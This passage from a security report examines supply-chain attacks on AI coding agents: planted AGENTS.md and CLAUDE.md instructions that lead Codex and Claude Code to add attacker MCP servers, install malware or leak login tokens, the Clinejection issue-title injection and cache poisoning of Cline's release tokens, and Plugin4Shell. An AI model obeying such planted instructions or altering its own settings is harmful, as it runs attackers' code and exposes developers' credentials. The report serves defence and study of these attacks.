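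Only the attack on Cursor relied on a model to carry it out. The project's published npm package stayed clean, so uninstalling it would not have helped. SafeDep advises anyone with an infected copy of the project to delete it without opening it in an editor or agent.

According to SafeDep, downloading the repository was safe, but opening it in VS Code or Claude Code ran the worm with no further interaction. Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, reports that several hooks in Hades, a successor to Miasma, also run without a prompt. VS Code and Claude Code both ask whether to trust an unfamiliar folder, so these descriptions probably apply best to developers who had already trusted the project before fetching the new commit.

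The worm reached five of the same maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, probably using a stolen GitHub token. SafeDep searched GitHub for the hooks and found them in 123 repositories, including one belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The search was incomplete, so the real number was probably higher. Fogel and Dataminr both count 73 affected Microsoft repositories, though Fogel attributes them to Hades and Dataminr to Miasma. None of these counts measures how many developers opened an infected copy.

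On June 9 an unknown person published what they claimed was Miasma's complete toolkit. According to Dataminr, it targets 15 coding agents.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes a case that the security company Forever Security reported on October 22, 2026. Forever's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The agent was working in the customer's Downloads folder, not in a project, and the instruction to install the package came from a hostile AGENTS.md file there.

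Browsers can save a file to the downloads folder without asking, and operating systems don't treat a text file as a program that needs approval. Forever therefore suspects that a website planted this customer's file. That route works in a demonstration, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* notes that the researchers couldn't determine how the file had arrived.

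Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes Forever's tests. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. Given any task in that folder, Codex first added the attacker's MCP server to its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90 percent of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. Because Codex changed its machine-wide settings, later sessions in other projects also started the server.

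Claude Code was harder to mislead. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction to route model requests through a supposed company server, and Claude Code followed it in about half of the attempts. The requests contained the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. In a later session, their server could also pose as the model and send requests to run commands. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts or the approval settings for either product, so the two success rates are only rough guides.

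About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, though these customers may not be typical. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code in that folder.

An agent can follow a project's coding conventions without having permission to change its own settings. Forever is therefore too generous to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products when it argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder.

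### How Claude Code's trust rules changed

Anthropic has already tightened the limits on what a project's settings can do before the user trusts the project. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

The first concerned hooks. Claude Code asked whether to trust a new folder and mentioned running files with the user's permission. Once the user agreed, it ran the project's hooks immediately, without showing the commands. Anthropic responded in August with a clearer warning.

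The second flaw was that a project could include a setting that approved its own MCP servers, and Claude Code then started them before the user had answered the question. In September, Anthropic changed this so that no server starts until the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain.

The third flaw involved the same kind of redirection that Forever later used. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code contacted that address with the user's access key before the user had answered the trust question. Since December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user to agree before sending any requests.

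These fixes stop a project from approving itself, but they don't limit what it can do after the user approves it, so they wouldn't stop Forever's attack. The approval dialog has also become less informative. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports Adversa AI's finding that an earlier dialog warned about MCP servers and let the user trust a folder with MCP disabled. From version 2.1, Claude Code asked only whether the user had created or trusted the project, with "yes" as the default.

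### What the countermeasures cost

Write protection stops an agent, or code running in its sandbox, from changing start-up files. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's sandbox already makes a project's .codex and .agents folders read-only, but leaves AGENTS.md writable unless the user adds a rule. With these files protected, the agent can't set up a server or update the project's instructions even when the developer wants it to, so the developer has to do it by hand. The protection also has to cover the home folder. It restricts only programs inside the sandbox, so SANDWORM_MODE's code, started from an ordinary terminal, could have changed any file the developer could. With Claude Code, companies can go further by setting the configuration centrally and preventing users from overriding it, but then a developer who wants a new tool may have to wait for an administrator.

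A harness can also ask for consent again when a definition changes. Otherwise, an attacker can get a harmless command approved and replace it later. daily.dev's *How AI Coding Tools Crushed the Endpoint Security Fortress* mentions such a "swap attack" on Cursor. Comparing only the command isn't enough. Miasma's hooks, for example, named a script, which an attacker could change without changing the hook. But if the harness compares the script too, every routine update triggers another consent request, and developers may stop reading the requests. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever says everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. Showing the exact command and only what has changed would at least give developers the information they need to answer.

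Reviewing start-up files as code takes less effort. SafeDep recommends it, as do Donenfeld and Vanunu, and SafeDep notes that most review processes ignore the folders that hold these files. A new hook in the online shop's settings is only a few lines long, so a reviewer who looks will probably see it. Long instruction files are harder to review, because a hostile sentence can sit among pages of ordinary advice. Review also has to be compulsory, since Miasma pushed its commits straight to the projects' main branches, where nobody had to approve them. Review can't catch changes in a developer's home folder, because they never appear in a proposed change to the project.

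A clean environment is the stronger measure for those. Each task starts on a fresh machine or in a fresh container, which the developer discards afterwards, along with any altered settings. The developer must then reinstall dependencies, wait longer for each task to start and do without saved logins and preferences. A developer who keeps the home folder between tasks to avoid this also keeps whatever an attacker has written there. However, a fresh copy of an infected repository still contains the attacker's files, and in NVIDIA's test the package wrote its instructions after the clean environment had started.

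## How does an untrusted build job reach release credentials?

Files left on a build service can do the same kind of damage as files left on a developer's laptop. A job that handles material from strangers saves files, and a later job that holds publishing credentials runs them. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. The most likely route to the publishing token began with the title of a bug report.

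### How jobs share files

Suppose the online shop's test job is given no secrets because it runs code written by hundreds of strangers, while its release job runs every night with a token for publishing to npm. The jobs run separately, but files can pass between them through a cache, an artifact or a shared workspace.

A cache stores the test job's folder of downloaded dependencies under a name, called a key, and a later job that uses the same key gets the folder back. An artifact is a file that a job uploads on purpose, such as a compiled program for the release job to publish. A workspace is the folder a job works in. Many build services run each job on a new machine and discard the workspace afterwards, but a company with its own build machine may keep the workspace, so the next job starts with the previous job's files still there.

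Keeping the npm token out of the test job stops code in that job from reading it, but the code can still change files that the release job will use. Suppose a dependency alters the cached copy of an image compression tool so that it also prints "hello". That night, the release job restores the cache and runs the tool, and "hello" appears in its log. Because the altered tool ran in the job that publishes the package, it could have tried to read the token.

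The cache key offers little protection. Projects often derive it from a hash of the lockfile, so that a job reuses the cached folder only if the list of dependencies hasn't changed. But the hash doesn't cover the files in the folder, so altering one doesn't change the key. With an artifact, the attacker may not need the release job to run anything, because the job publishes the altered file and the shop's users run it.

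### From an issue title to a command

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a job to triage new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests. The job started Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and let it run shell commands, edit files and search the web. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job by opening an issue.

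In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how a stranger could take over this job. The job inserted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. Khan made his title look like an error message, with a note that a helper package was needed before the work could continue. Claude installed the package, and its install script ran before the model could inspect it.

The package's address pointed to an imposter commit, which exists only in another person's copy of a repository but which GitHub also serves under the original's name. The address looked trustworthy because it began with the name of Cline's own repository. According to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026), attackers later used imposter commits to replace every tagged version of issues-helper, a ready-made build step that many projects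 use. Projects that requested the step by version number then ran code that stole credentials from their build jobs.

npm 12's default refusal of git addresses would now block the install command in Khan's test. That alone wouldn't have protected Cline, because an agent with a shell can run a stranger's code in many other ways.

The triage job appeared to give an attacker little access. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, the job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code. The only valuable secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's models.

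### From the triage job to the release job

GitHub divides a repository's caches into scopes by branch. Cline's triage job and nightly release job both ran on the default branch, the project's main line of code, so they shared a scope. Any job can read and write the caches in its scope under any key, even if it was never set up to use caching. Willison (2026) writes that both jobs stored their dependencies under the same key, but by Khan's account the attack didn't require that. Code in the triage job could use the release job's keys, which anyone could work out from the lockfile in Cline's public repository.

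The triage job couldn't directly replace a cache entry, because jobs can't overwrite existing entries and this one lacked permission to delete them. However, GitHub deletes entries when a repository's caches exceed 10 GB, starting with those unused the longest. It used to do this only once every 24 hours, but since November 20, 2025, it has done so immediately, which made the attack much easier. Code in a single triage run could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same keys.

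Cline's nightly release job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC and restored its dependencies from the cache. The job held tokens for publishing to npm and to two editor extension marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent Open VSX. The production release job didn't use the cache, so it might seem that an attacker could have reached only the nightly test versions.

The nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two extension marketplaces issue tokens per publisher, not per extension, and the same publisher account owned both the nightly and the production extension. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and production command-line versions as the same package. After Khan's post, Cline told him that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. That approval protected Cline's release job, but someone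 with a copy of the token could publish without using the job.

Cline had a reported 5 million installations, and an editor can update an extension automatically, so a malicious release could have reached many developers' machines before anyone noticed. In November 2026, Worty and Madder reported for the security company Depi that a comparable chain in OpenAI's Codex repository had given them control over what OpenAI would publish to npm (*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*).

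### What happened to Cline

Khan reproduced the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran the install command in every attempt. After the unauthorised release, he added a note to his post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, saying that he had tested only on the copy. His test shows that an issue title could cause a stranger's code to run. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's public job definitions, although he had used the same cache technique successfully against other projects.

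Someone other than Khan targeted Cline's real repository. Michael Bargury investigated using Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and searched a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that on January 28 an unknown account opened an issue on Cline's repository with a title copied from Khan's tests. The attacker probably found the wording in Khan's copy of the repository, which was public at the time. About five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed its title to "user error". This happened 12 days before Khan's post appeared, so the post can't have given the attacker the idea.

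Khan, who had been checking Cline's build logs since reporting the flaw, then saw signs of tampering. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly release runs failed at a clean-up step that rarely fails, without printing anything. A demonstration tool that Khan had published earlier causes the same silent failure when it malfunctions. The cache entry also seemed to lack the dependencies it should have contained. Khan concluded that someone had poisoned the caches, perhaps with his tool, but he couldn't confirm that the attacker had entered through the triage job.

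The release of cline 2.3.0 on February 17 proves that somebody had a working npm token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that how they got it is still unconfirmed. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the triage job and the cache, but never states that this is how the token was stolen. The Hacker News reports that the attack followed Khan's chain exactly, which the evidence does not establish.

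Bargury is confident that the account behind the January issue also published the release, but his working notes, in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), still list whether a third person had obtained the stolen tokens as an open question. Khan's chain is the best available explanation because it fits the hostile issue, the failed runs and the stolen token. Settling the matter would require a record of the token leaving a poisoned nightly run, and none is public.

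### The token that stayed active

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage job |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan writes three more times, including to Cline's chief executive |
| January 28 | An unknown attacker opens the hostile issue |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release runs fail with signs of cache tampering |
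| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the triage job within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline; Khan tells Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes cline 2.3.0 on npm |
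| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| February 17, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline's assurance of February 11 was wrong. The company had replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that Cline checked its work on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active. The exposed token didn't appear on that page. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake, and the anonymous email was a good reason to try.

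The unauthorised version of Cline differed from the previous release only in its package.json file, which had a new version number and an install script. The script installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose skills ClawHub distributes. Cline's advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes OpenClaw as unrelated to Cline and not malicious.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to the AI Incident Database, but the release remained the current version for about eight hours. The Hacker News cites StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. This is close to normal traffic, since Socket put Cline's usual downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. As with other download counts, the number of people affected was probably smaller, though Microsoft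 saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Henrik Plate of Endor Labs considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malware and the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. That is a fair judgement of the damage, but the attacker could just as easily have made the script install a credential stealer.

Cline also looked for other unauthorised releases and found none. It compared its npm packages file by file with the source code, and checked that every version of its editor extensions corresponded to an approved run of a release job. The extension check is weaker, because a nightly run that restored a poisoned cache would also have counted as approved. There is no evidence that anyone altered an extension this way, but the check can't rule it out.

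### When the job itself runs the text

A stranger's issue can also take over a build job that doesn't use a model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report in The Register on a campaign that the security company Radware discovered while studying prompt injection. On September 1, 2026, an attacker posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes to 61 public repositories, nearly all within 43 minutes. Each contained a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page, so a maintainer reading the post in a browser wouldn't have seen the command.

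The attack depended on how a project's automation handled the text. Suppose the shop has a job that records new issues with this line:

`echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"`

GitHub replaces the expression in the double braces with the issue's title before passing the line to the shell. If the title is `$(date +%Y)`, the shell runs it as a command and the log shows "New issue: 2026". The same thing happened with the customer's city in the skill's usage line, except that here the project's own script puts the text into the command, so no model has to copy it.

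In the campaign, the hidden commands tried to collect the job's environment variables, named values often used to pass secrets to build jobs, and send them to the attacker's server. The targets included Trivy, the scanner through which attackers had earlier reached LiteLLM's credentials. Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases, but couldn't establish whether the attacker had gained permission to change code or had altered any software.

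The posts came from 74 GitHub accounts. Many had a history of genuine development work, so Radware thinks the attacker had taken them over. A project that lets only established accounts trigger its jobs might therefore have accepted some of these posts. InfoQ (2026) recommends a stricter rule for jobs that comments can start, under which only the project's own members can trigger them.

InfoQ's advice follows an earlier campaign in which five attacks succeeded. Two exploited job definitions that pasted outside text into shell commands. The other three exploited jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change but run with the project's own permissions. The projects had set up these jobs to download the outsider's code, which could then run with those permissions. Because the privileged job downloads the hostile code itself, the attacker doesn't need a cache or any other handover to deliver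 it.

A reliable fix for the shell problem is for the job definition to store the issue's title in an environment variable and have the script refer to the variable by name. The shell then prints the title without running any part of it. This wouldn't have protected Cline's triage job, because a model had to read the title.

Owen also relays the researchers' advice to separate jobs that outsiders can trigger from jobs with greater permissions. This applies whether or not a model is involved, because code that gets into a job on the default branch through a shell command can write to the same caches as code that a model installed.

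### What Cline changed

Rizwan lists the changes Cline had made by February 24. Each one breaks the chain at a different point.

| Change | What an attacker can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Removed the AI triage jobs | Get a command onto Cline's build machines through an issue title |
| Stopped using caches in every job that handles publishing credentials | Pass altered files from another job to a release job through the cache |
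| Replaced all publishing credentials and revoked the old ones | Use tokens stolen before the change |
| Replaced long-lived npm tokens with credentials issued for each release run | Steal an npm token from a job and publish with it days later |
| Required a test of the actual credential after every revocation | Benefit from a token that Cline wrongly believes it has revoked |

Removing the triage jobs closed the entry point that Khan had found, and Cline says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Removing caches from the release jobs also protects against code that gets into an ordinary job by another route, such as a malicious dependency in a test run. Each release then takes a few extra minutes because it has to download the dependencies again.

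The change to the caches is more important than the new npm credentials. The new credentials would have prevented the February 17 release, which used a token that still worked eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. But they offer less protection against code already running inside the release job, since that code could try to publish while the job's own credential is valid.

Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name and publisher account, with credentials that can't publish production releases. Rizwan's list doesn't include this. Without it, an attacker who found another way into the nightly job could still reach the users of Cline's production releases.

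## What do pinning and waiting periods guarantee?

A poisoned build cache works because the release job looks up a folder by its key without checking the contents. Installing a package or plugin carries a similar risk, because the code under a familiar label can differ from what the developer expects. Developers may want three guarantees, which are easy to confuse. "Same name" means the copy has the label they asked for, such as version 4.2 of the date package. "Same bytes" means the copy is identical to one someone recorded earlier. "Safe bytes" means the copy does no harm.

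Pinning restricts an installation to an exact version or set of files. It can guarantee that each installation gets the same bytes, but not that those bytes are safe. A waiting period keeps out releases that are only hours or days old. It guarantees neither identical bytes nor safety, but it gives other people time to discover that a release is malicious.

### What each kind of pin provides

| Mechanism | Same name | Same bytes | Safe bytes |
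|---|---|---|---|
| Version number on npm or PyPI | Yes | Only because the registry doesn't let publishers replace a released file | No |
| Git tag, a label for a commit | Yes | No, because whoever controls the repository can move the tag | No |
| Lockfile hash | Yes | Yes, because the package manager compares the hash with the download | No |
| Git commit pin | Yes, through the repository's address | Yes, if the program checks which commit it received | No |
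| Marketplace review | Yes | Only together with a pin to the reviewed commit | A reviewer's opinion of the code at one moment |

A lockfile hash doesn't protect against a new version that is already malicious, because npm records that version's hash. It mainly protects machines that install afterwards, such as the one that runs the test job. Those machines should use `npm ci` rather than `npm install`, which can rewrite the lockfile. `npm ci` stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies.

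A commit pin also identifies exact files, because Git calculates a commit's hash from its contents, but those files can be an attacker's. In Khan's test on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude ran an install command that contained the full hash of Khan's imposter commit, so the pin only ensured that npm fetched the code he had planted.

Pins also don't cover anything a program fetches later. Red Hat points out in its guide to securing Claude Code plugins that a plugin can contain the address of a remote MCP server, and pins don't control what that server returns.

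### How Plugin4Shell got past the pin

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where an agent can download each plugin, often from a git repository. After reviewing a plugin, the marketplace's operator can pin the reviewed commit by adding its hash to the catalogue entry. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, describes how four coding agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it.

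Git lets a branch have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch. Suppose a marketplace has pinned the shop's database plugin to a reviewed commit. Whoever controls the plugin's repository could name a branch after that commit's hash and put a version there that also prints "hello". The agent would install this version and report that it had installed the reviewed one.

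Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all had this flaw. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but a branch with a particular name could replace it in the next step. A simple fix for both problems is for the agent to use Git after the download to check which commit is in the folder, and stop if it differs from the pin.

The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, but not of the marketplace. The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who stole the author's account.

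Automatic updates extended the flaw to plugins that developers had installed long before. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace pins a newer commit, the agent downloads the plugin again without checking the result. In the attack described in *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), the attacker gets a clean plugin approved, submits a harmless update, and swaps the code after the marketplace has pinned that update. AIR calls this "zero-click", which is fair, although the developer must have installed the plugin at some point.

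### Which agents have a fix?

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on September 27.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix by September 17, according to AIR; Digital Matters found none in the changelog ten days later |
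| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it and has moved consumers to Antigravity CLI |

Gemini CLI is still available to enterprise customers, according to 三村 (2026) in *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避*. 三村 found no CVE number for Plugin4Shell and no report of a real attack using it.

Anthropic's release notes for the fixed version cover connection drops and scrolling but not the flaw. OpenAI's changelog has one short line about verifying plugin checkouts. As with OpenCode's login flaw, a developer who relies on release notes to decide when to update could easily have missed Anthropic's fix.

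AIR and GitHub disagree about how exposed Copilot is. According to Sakis, GitHub responded that its platform blocks branch names that look like commit hashes. This is true, as AIR acknowledges, so the trick doesn't work with plugins hosted on GitHub. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers can allow such names. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a pinned installation as immune to branch changes. Copilot can't guarantee this for every host it supports unless it checks the commit itself, so AIR has the better argument. A company that can't wait for a fix can restrict Copilot to plugins hosted on GitHub.

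In November, GitHub added a setting that may make such restrictions easier. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, administrators can now require skills, hooks, MCP servers and extensions to come through plugins. This gives a company one channel to supervise, but also makes the integrity of plugin installations more important.

### Was it the first flaw of its kind?

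AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is wrong as stated. The flaw in mcp-remote had been public since July 2025. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* had already examined how skills from Claude Code marketplaces could steer an agent's choice of packages. Red Hat's guide, published a month before AIR's post, describes a flaw in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, that let a file planted in a project pass instructions to the model.

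Pillar Security reports that after the compromise of Trivy's build pipeline, attackers used stolen marketplace credentials to publish a malicious editor extension. The extension started coding agents with their restrictions turned off and prompted them to collect credentials.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in the agents, and AIR argues that only a change to the agents can fully repair it, even though AIR contrasts its finding with earlier work on models and agents. A narrower claim is more plausible. Plugin4Shell may well be the first publicly known case of several agents failing to verify a commit pin, since none of the earlier cases involved that.

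Discussion of pins can make them seem more common among plugins than they are. A catalogue of Claude Code plugins can include a commit hash for an entry, but without one the user gets whatever is on the default branch that day. Red Hat overstates the problem when it writes that Claude Code plugins have no version pinning or content hashes at all.

### When a trusted item turns hostile

A working pin keeps the old files in place until the next update. Someone then has to decide whether to trust the new files as much as the old ones, and a good track record is only weak evidence that they are safe.

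AIR's earlier research on what it calls SkillJacking concerned 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories had been taken over. Both figures come from AIR, which offers companies its own plugin marketplace. Help Net Security writes that AIR found skills that others had hijacked, while Sakis understands that AIR took them over itself. Either way, users who followed the default branch would have received the new owner's code at their next update, while those who stayed on a verified old commit would not.

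codexui-android, an npm package that provides a remote interface for Codex, didn't need a hijacker. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that it worked as advertised for about a month. Then an update on npm added code that stole the user's Codex login tokens. One of these tokens doesn't expire, so removing the package wouldn't end the attacker's access. A lockfile from the first month would have kept the clean version, but only until someone accepted the update.

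The project's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it wouldn't have helped. A developer would have had to compare it with the package on npm. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build produced a package, can make such a mismatch easier to find.

A well-known product name can attract trust even when the release has no track record. In *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that an attacker published a malicious Claude Code extension in the Cursor code editor's marketplace. The extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that can let an outsider in. Pinning that release would have preserved the malicious extension exactly.

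### How a waiting period works

A registry records when it received each version of a package. With a seven-day waiting period, the package manager ignores versions less than seven days old and picks the newest remaining version that fits the project's requirements. npm, pnpm and uv all have a setting for this. The rule has to cover indirect dependencies too, because an old version of a package can pull in a brand-new version of a dependency.

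A waiting period should be measured from the date of each release rather than from the package's first publication. The package codexui-android was about a month old when it became malicious, so a rule against new packages would have let it through. With a rule against new releases, the malicious update would have restarted the waiting period.

Waiting periods are harder to apply to plugins and skills that come straight from git. The author of a commit can set its date, so an attacker could make a new commit look a year old. A marketplace could instead record when it first saw a commit and delay the new pin by a week. But if the agent doesn't verify pins, an attacker could still swap the code after the week is over.

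### One day or seven?

The table applies both waits to the incidents whose timing is reasonably clear, and to codexui-android, whose timing isn't. It assumes the wait covers every installation, although ClawHub skills don't come through npm or PyPI.

| Incident | Time until removal or discovery | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | About three hours | Prevents the installation | Prevents the installation |
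| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A few hours | Prevents the installation | Prevents the installation |
| Nx, August 2025 | Just over five hours | Prevents the installation | Prevents the installation |
| Malicious ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Several days for the earliest ones | Too short for many | Probably long enough for most |
| codexui-android | Unclear | Helps only if someone exposes the update within a day | Helps only if someone exposes it within a week |

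For the hijacked packages, waiting one day brings nearly all the benefit. The other six days help against malware that takes longer to find, and the ClawHub skills suggest that such malware isn't rare. However, the table includes only attacks that somebody discovered, usually quickly, so it probably makes waiting look more effective than it is.

A waiting period delays a clean replacement as much as the bad version. The unauthorised release of Cline stayed current for about eight hours. With a one-day wait, it would have become old enough to install at 3:26 the next morning, and the clean version only at 11:23. npm would probably still have avoided the bad version, because Cline had marked it as deprecated and npm tries to avoid such versions. But a waiting period is dependable only if the registry removes a malicious release before the wait ends.

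The setting also has to apply to the program that installs the package. FutureSearch received the malicious LiteLLM through an MCP plugin in its editor, and a rule saved in one project may not apply to such a plugin. A rule for the whole machine covers more programs, though an agent that can edit the developer's settings could still change it.

### Does waiting delay security fixes?

A waiting period also delays security fixes, and a week can be far too long when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Attackers can also compare the fixed version with the previous one to find the flaw, even if nobody has announced it.

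For many flaws, though, waiting adds little risk. Anthropic released its Plugin4Shell fix on June 16, so a developer with a seven-day wait would have received it on June 23, twelve weeks before AIR published the flaw. OpenCode fixed its login flaw on September 28, three weeks before Pillar published the details, so a developer who waited a week would again have had the fix before publication.

Even without a waiting period, agents often add package versions that are much more than a week out of date. Tencent (2026) tested widely used coding agents and found that models tend to add old versions that were common in their training data, leaving known flaws open to attack. Sharma and colleagues also saw agents declare outdated versions. A pin can leave known flaws open too, and unlike a waiting period, it lasts until someone changes it. Sakis notes that Claude Code and Codex normally update themselves,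 so the people still exposed to Plugin4Shell are mainly those who turned off automatic updates or pinned an old version.

An urgent fix needs an exception to the waiting period, limited to the exact version that contains the fix. A person should approve the exception after checking the project's own security notice. An agent shouldn't be able to grant it, because an attacker could write a README or bug report that describes a malicious release as an urgent security update.

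### Does somebody else have to install it first?

Malicious packages can be detected during a waiting period even if every developer waits, because companies that monitor registries look for them without needing a customer to install them first. StepSecurity, for example, detected the unauthorised Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared by monitoring npm. If only victims found malicious packages, a universal seven-day wait would delay detection until the eighth day.

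The objection is stronger for LiteLLM. FutureSearch found that malware because it had installed the package and a bug crashed the machine. If FutureSearch had also waited a week, we can't be sure a scanner would have found the malware in time. Widespread waiting would therefore make users more dependent on automated detection.

Attackers could also keep a package harmless for longer than any common waiting period. SANDWORM_MODE's code already paused before unpacking its second stage. A longer delay slows the attack and gives researchers more time to examine the code, but it could defeat a defence that relies on somebody seeing malicious behaviour.

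## How well do scanners and approval checks work?

A waiting period helps only if someone discovers the malware before the period ends. PyPI receives thousands of uploads a day, so automated scanners do much of that work. Other checks run on the developer's machine while the agent works. Each check runs at a different time and uses different information.

| Check | When it happens | What information it has | What it lacks |
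|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency check, such as YUL | Before the agent saves a dependency in the project's manifest, the file that lists them | The name and version, and the registry's latest release | Any sign of whether the release is malicious |
| Install-time guard | When the agent issues an install command | The packages requested and a database of known malware | Malware that nobody has reported |
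| Package or skill scanner | After publication, ideally before anyone installs it | The code and description | The author's purpose, and anything the code downloads later |
| Approval by a person | Before a command runs | The command and usually the agent's explanation | The code that the command will start |
| Approval by a model | Before a command runs | In Claude Code, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The tool outputs that led to the command |

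If a warning arrives after installation, malware may already have run. A warning about a security flaw is still useful at that point, because the developer can replace the flawed version before shipping the program, but the agent may not pass it on. Bagmar and Saraf had two models install 20 JavaScript package versions with known security flaws, and npm printed a warning after installing each one. Claude Opus 4.8 relayed the warning all 20 times, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

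### Checking a dependency as the agent writes it

YUL, Sharma and colleagues' tool, uses a hook to intercept changes to a manifest before they reach the disk. It looks up each package's latest release in the registry and blocks the change if the agent has chosen an older version, a version range that excludes the latest release, or a package that doesn't exist. The model receives instructions for fixing the change and tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt. YUL also checks install commands that name a version, but it allows those that don't because they normally fetch the latest release.

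The test covered 60 tasks, ten for each of six kinds of dependency: Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and Rust packages, and ready-made build steps for GitHub Actions. Two agents did each task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs. With YUL, Opus 5.5 first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first wrote an outdated version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52. More than half of these corrections involved GitHub Actions, where no install command looks up the latest version. For those, YUL suggests an exact commit, so the correction also pins the build step.

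Two of the five failures involved a part of Rust manifests that YUL doesn't read. In a third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection. This was an understandable mistake, because OpenCode presented the message as an error from the file-writing tool without saying that it came from YUL. Claude Code labels such messages as hook output and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. Opus never flagged YUL's messages as a possible prompt injection.

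Sharma and colleagues don't report how much time or how many tokens the lookups and retries use. YUL can't read dependencies that a program assembles as it runs, which Python's older setup.py files allow.

A more serious limitation is that YUL checks whether a release is new, not whether it is safe. During the Axios attack, it would have rejected the clean previous version and directed the agent to the malicious one, which npm listed as the latest. YUL therefore conflicts with a waiting period for new releases, unless it recommends the newest release that has passed that period.

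### Checking the install command

Install-time guards such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain wrap the package manager and block packages listed in a malware database. They could have blocked the malicious Axios version once the database listed it, but they allow outdated versions that aren't listed.

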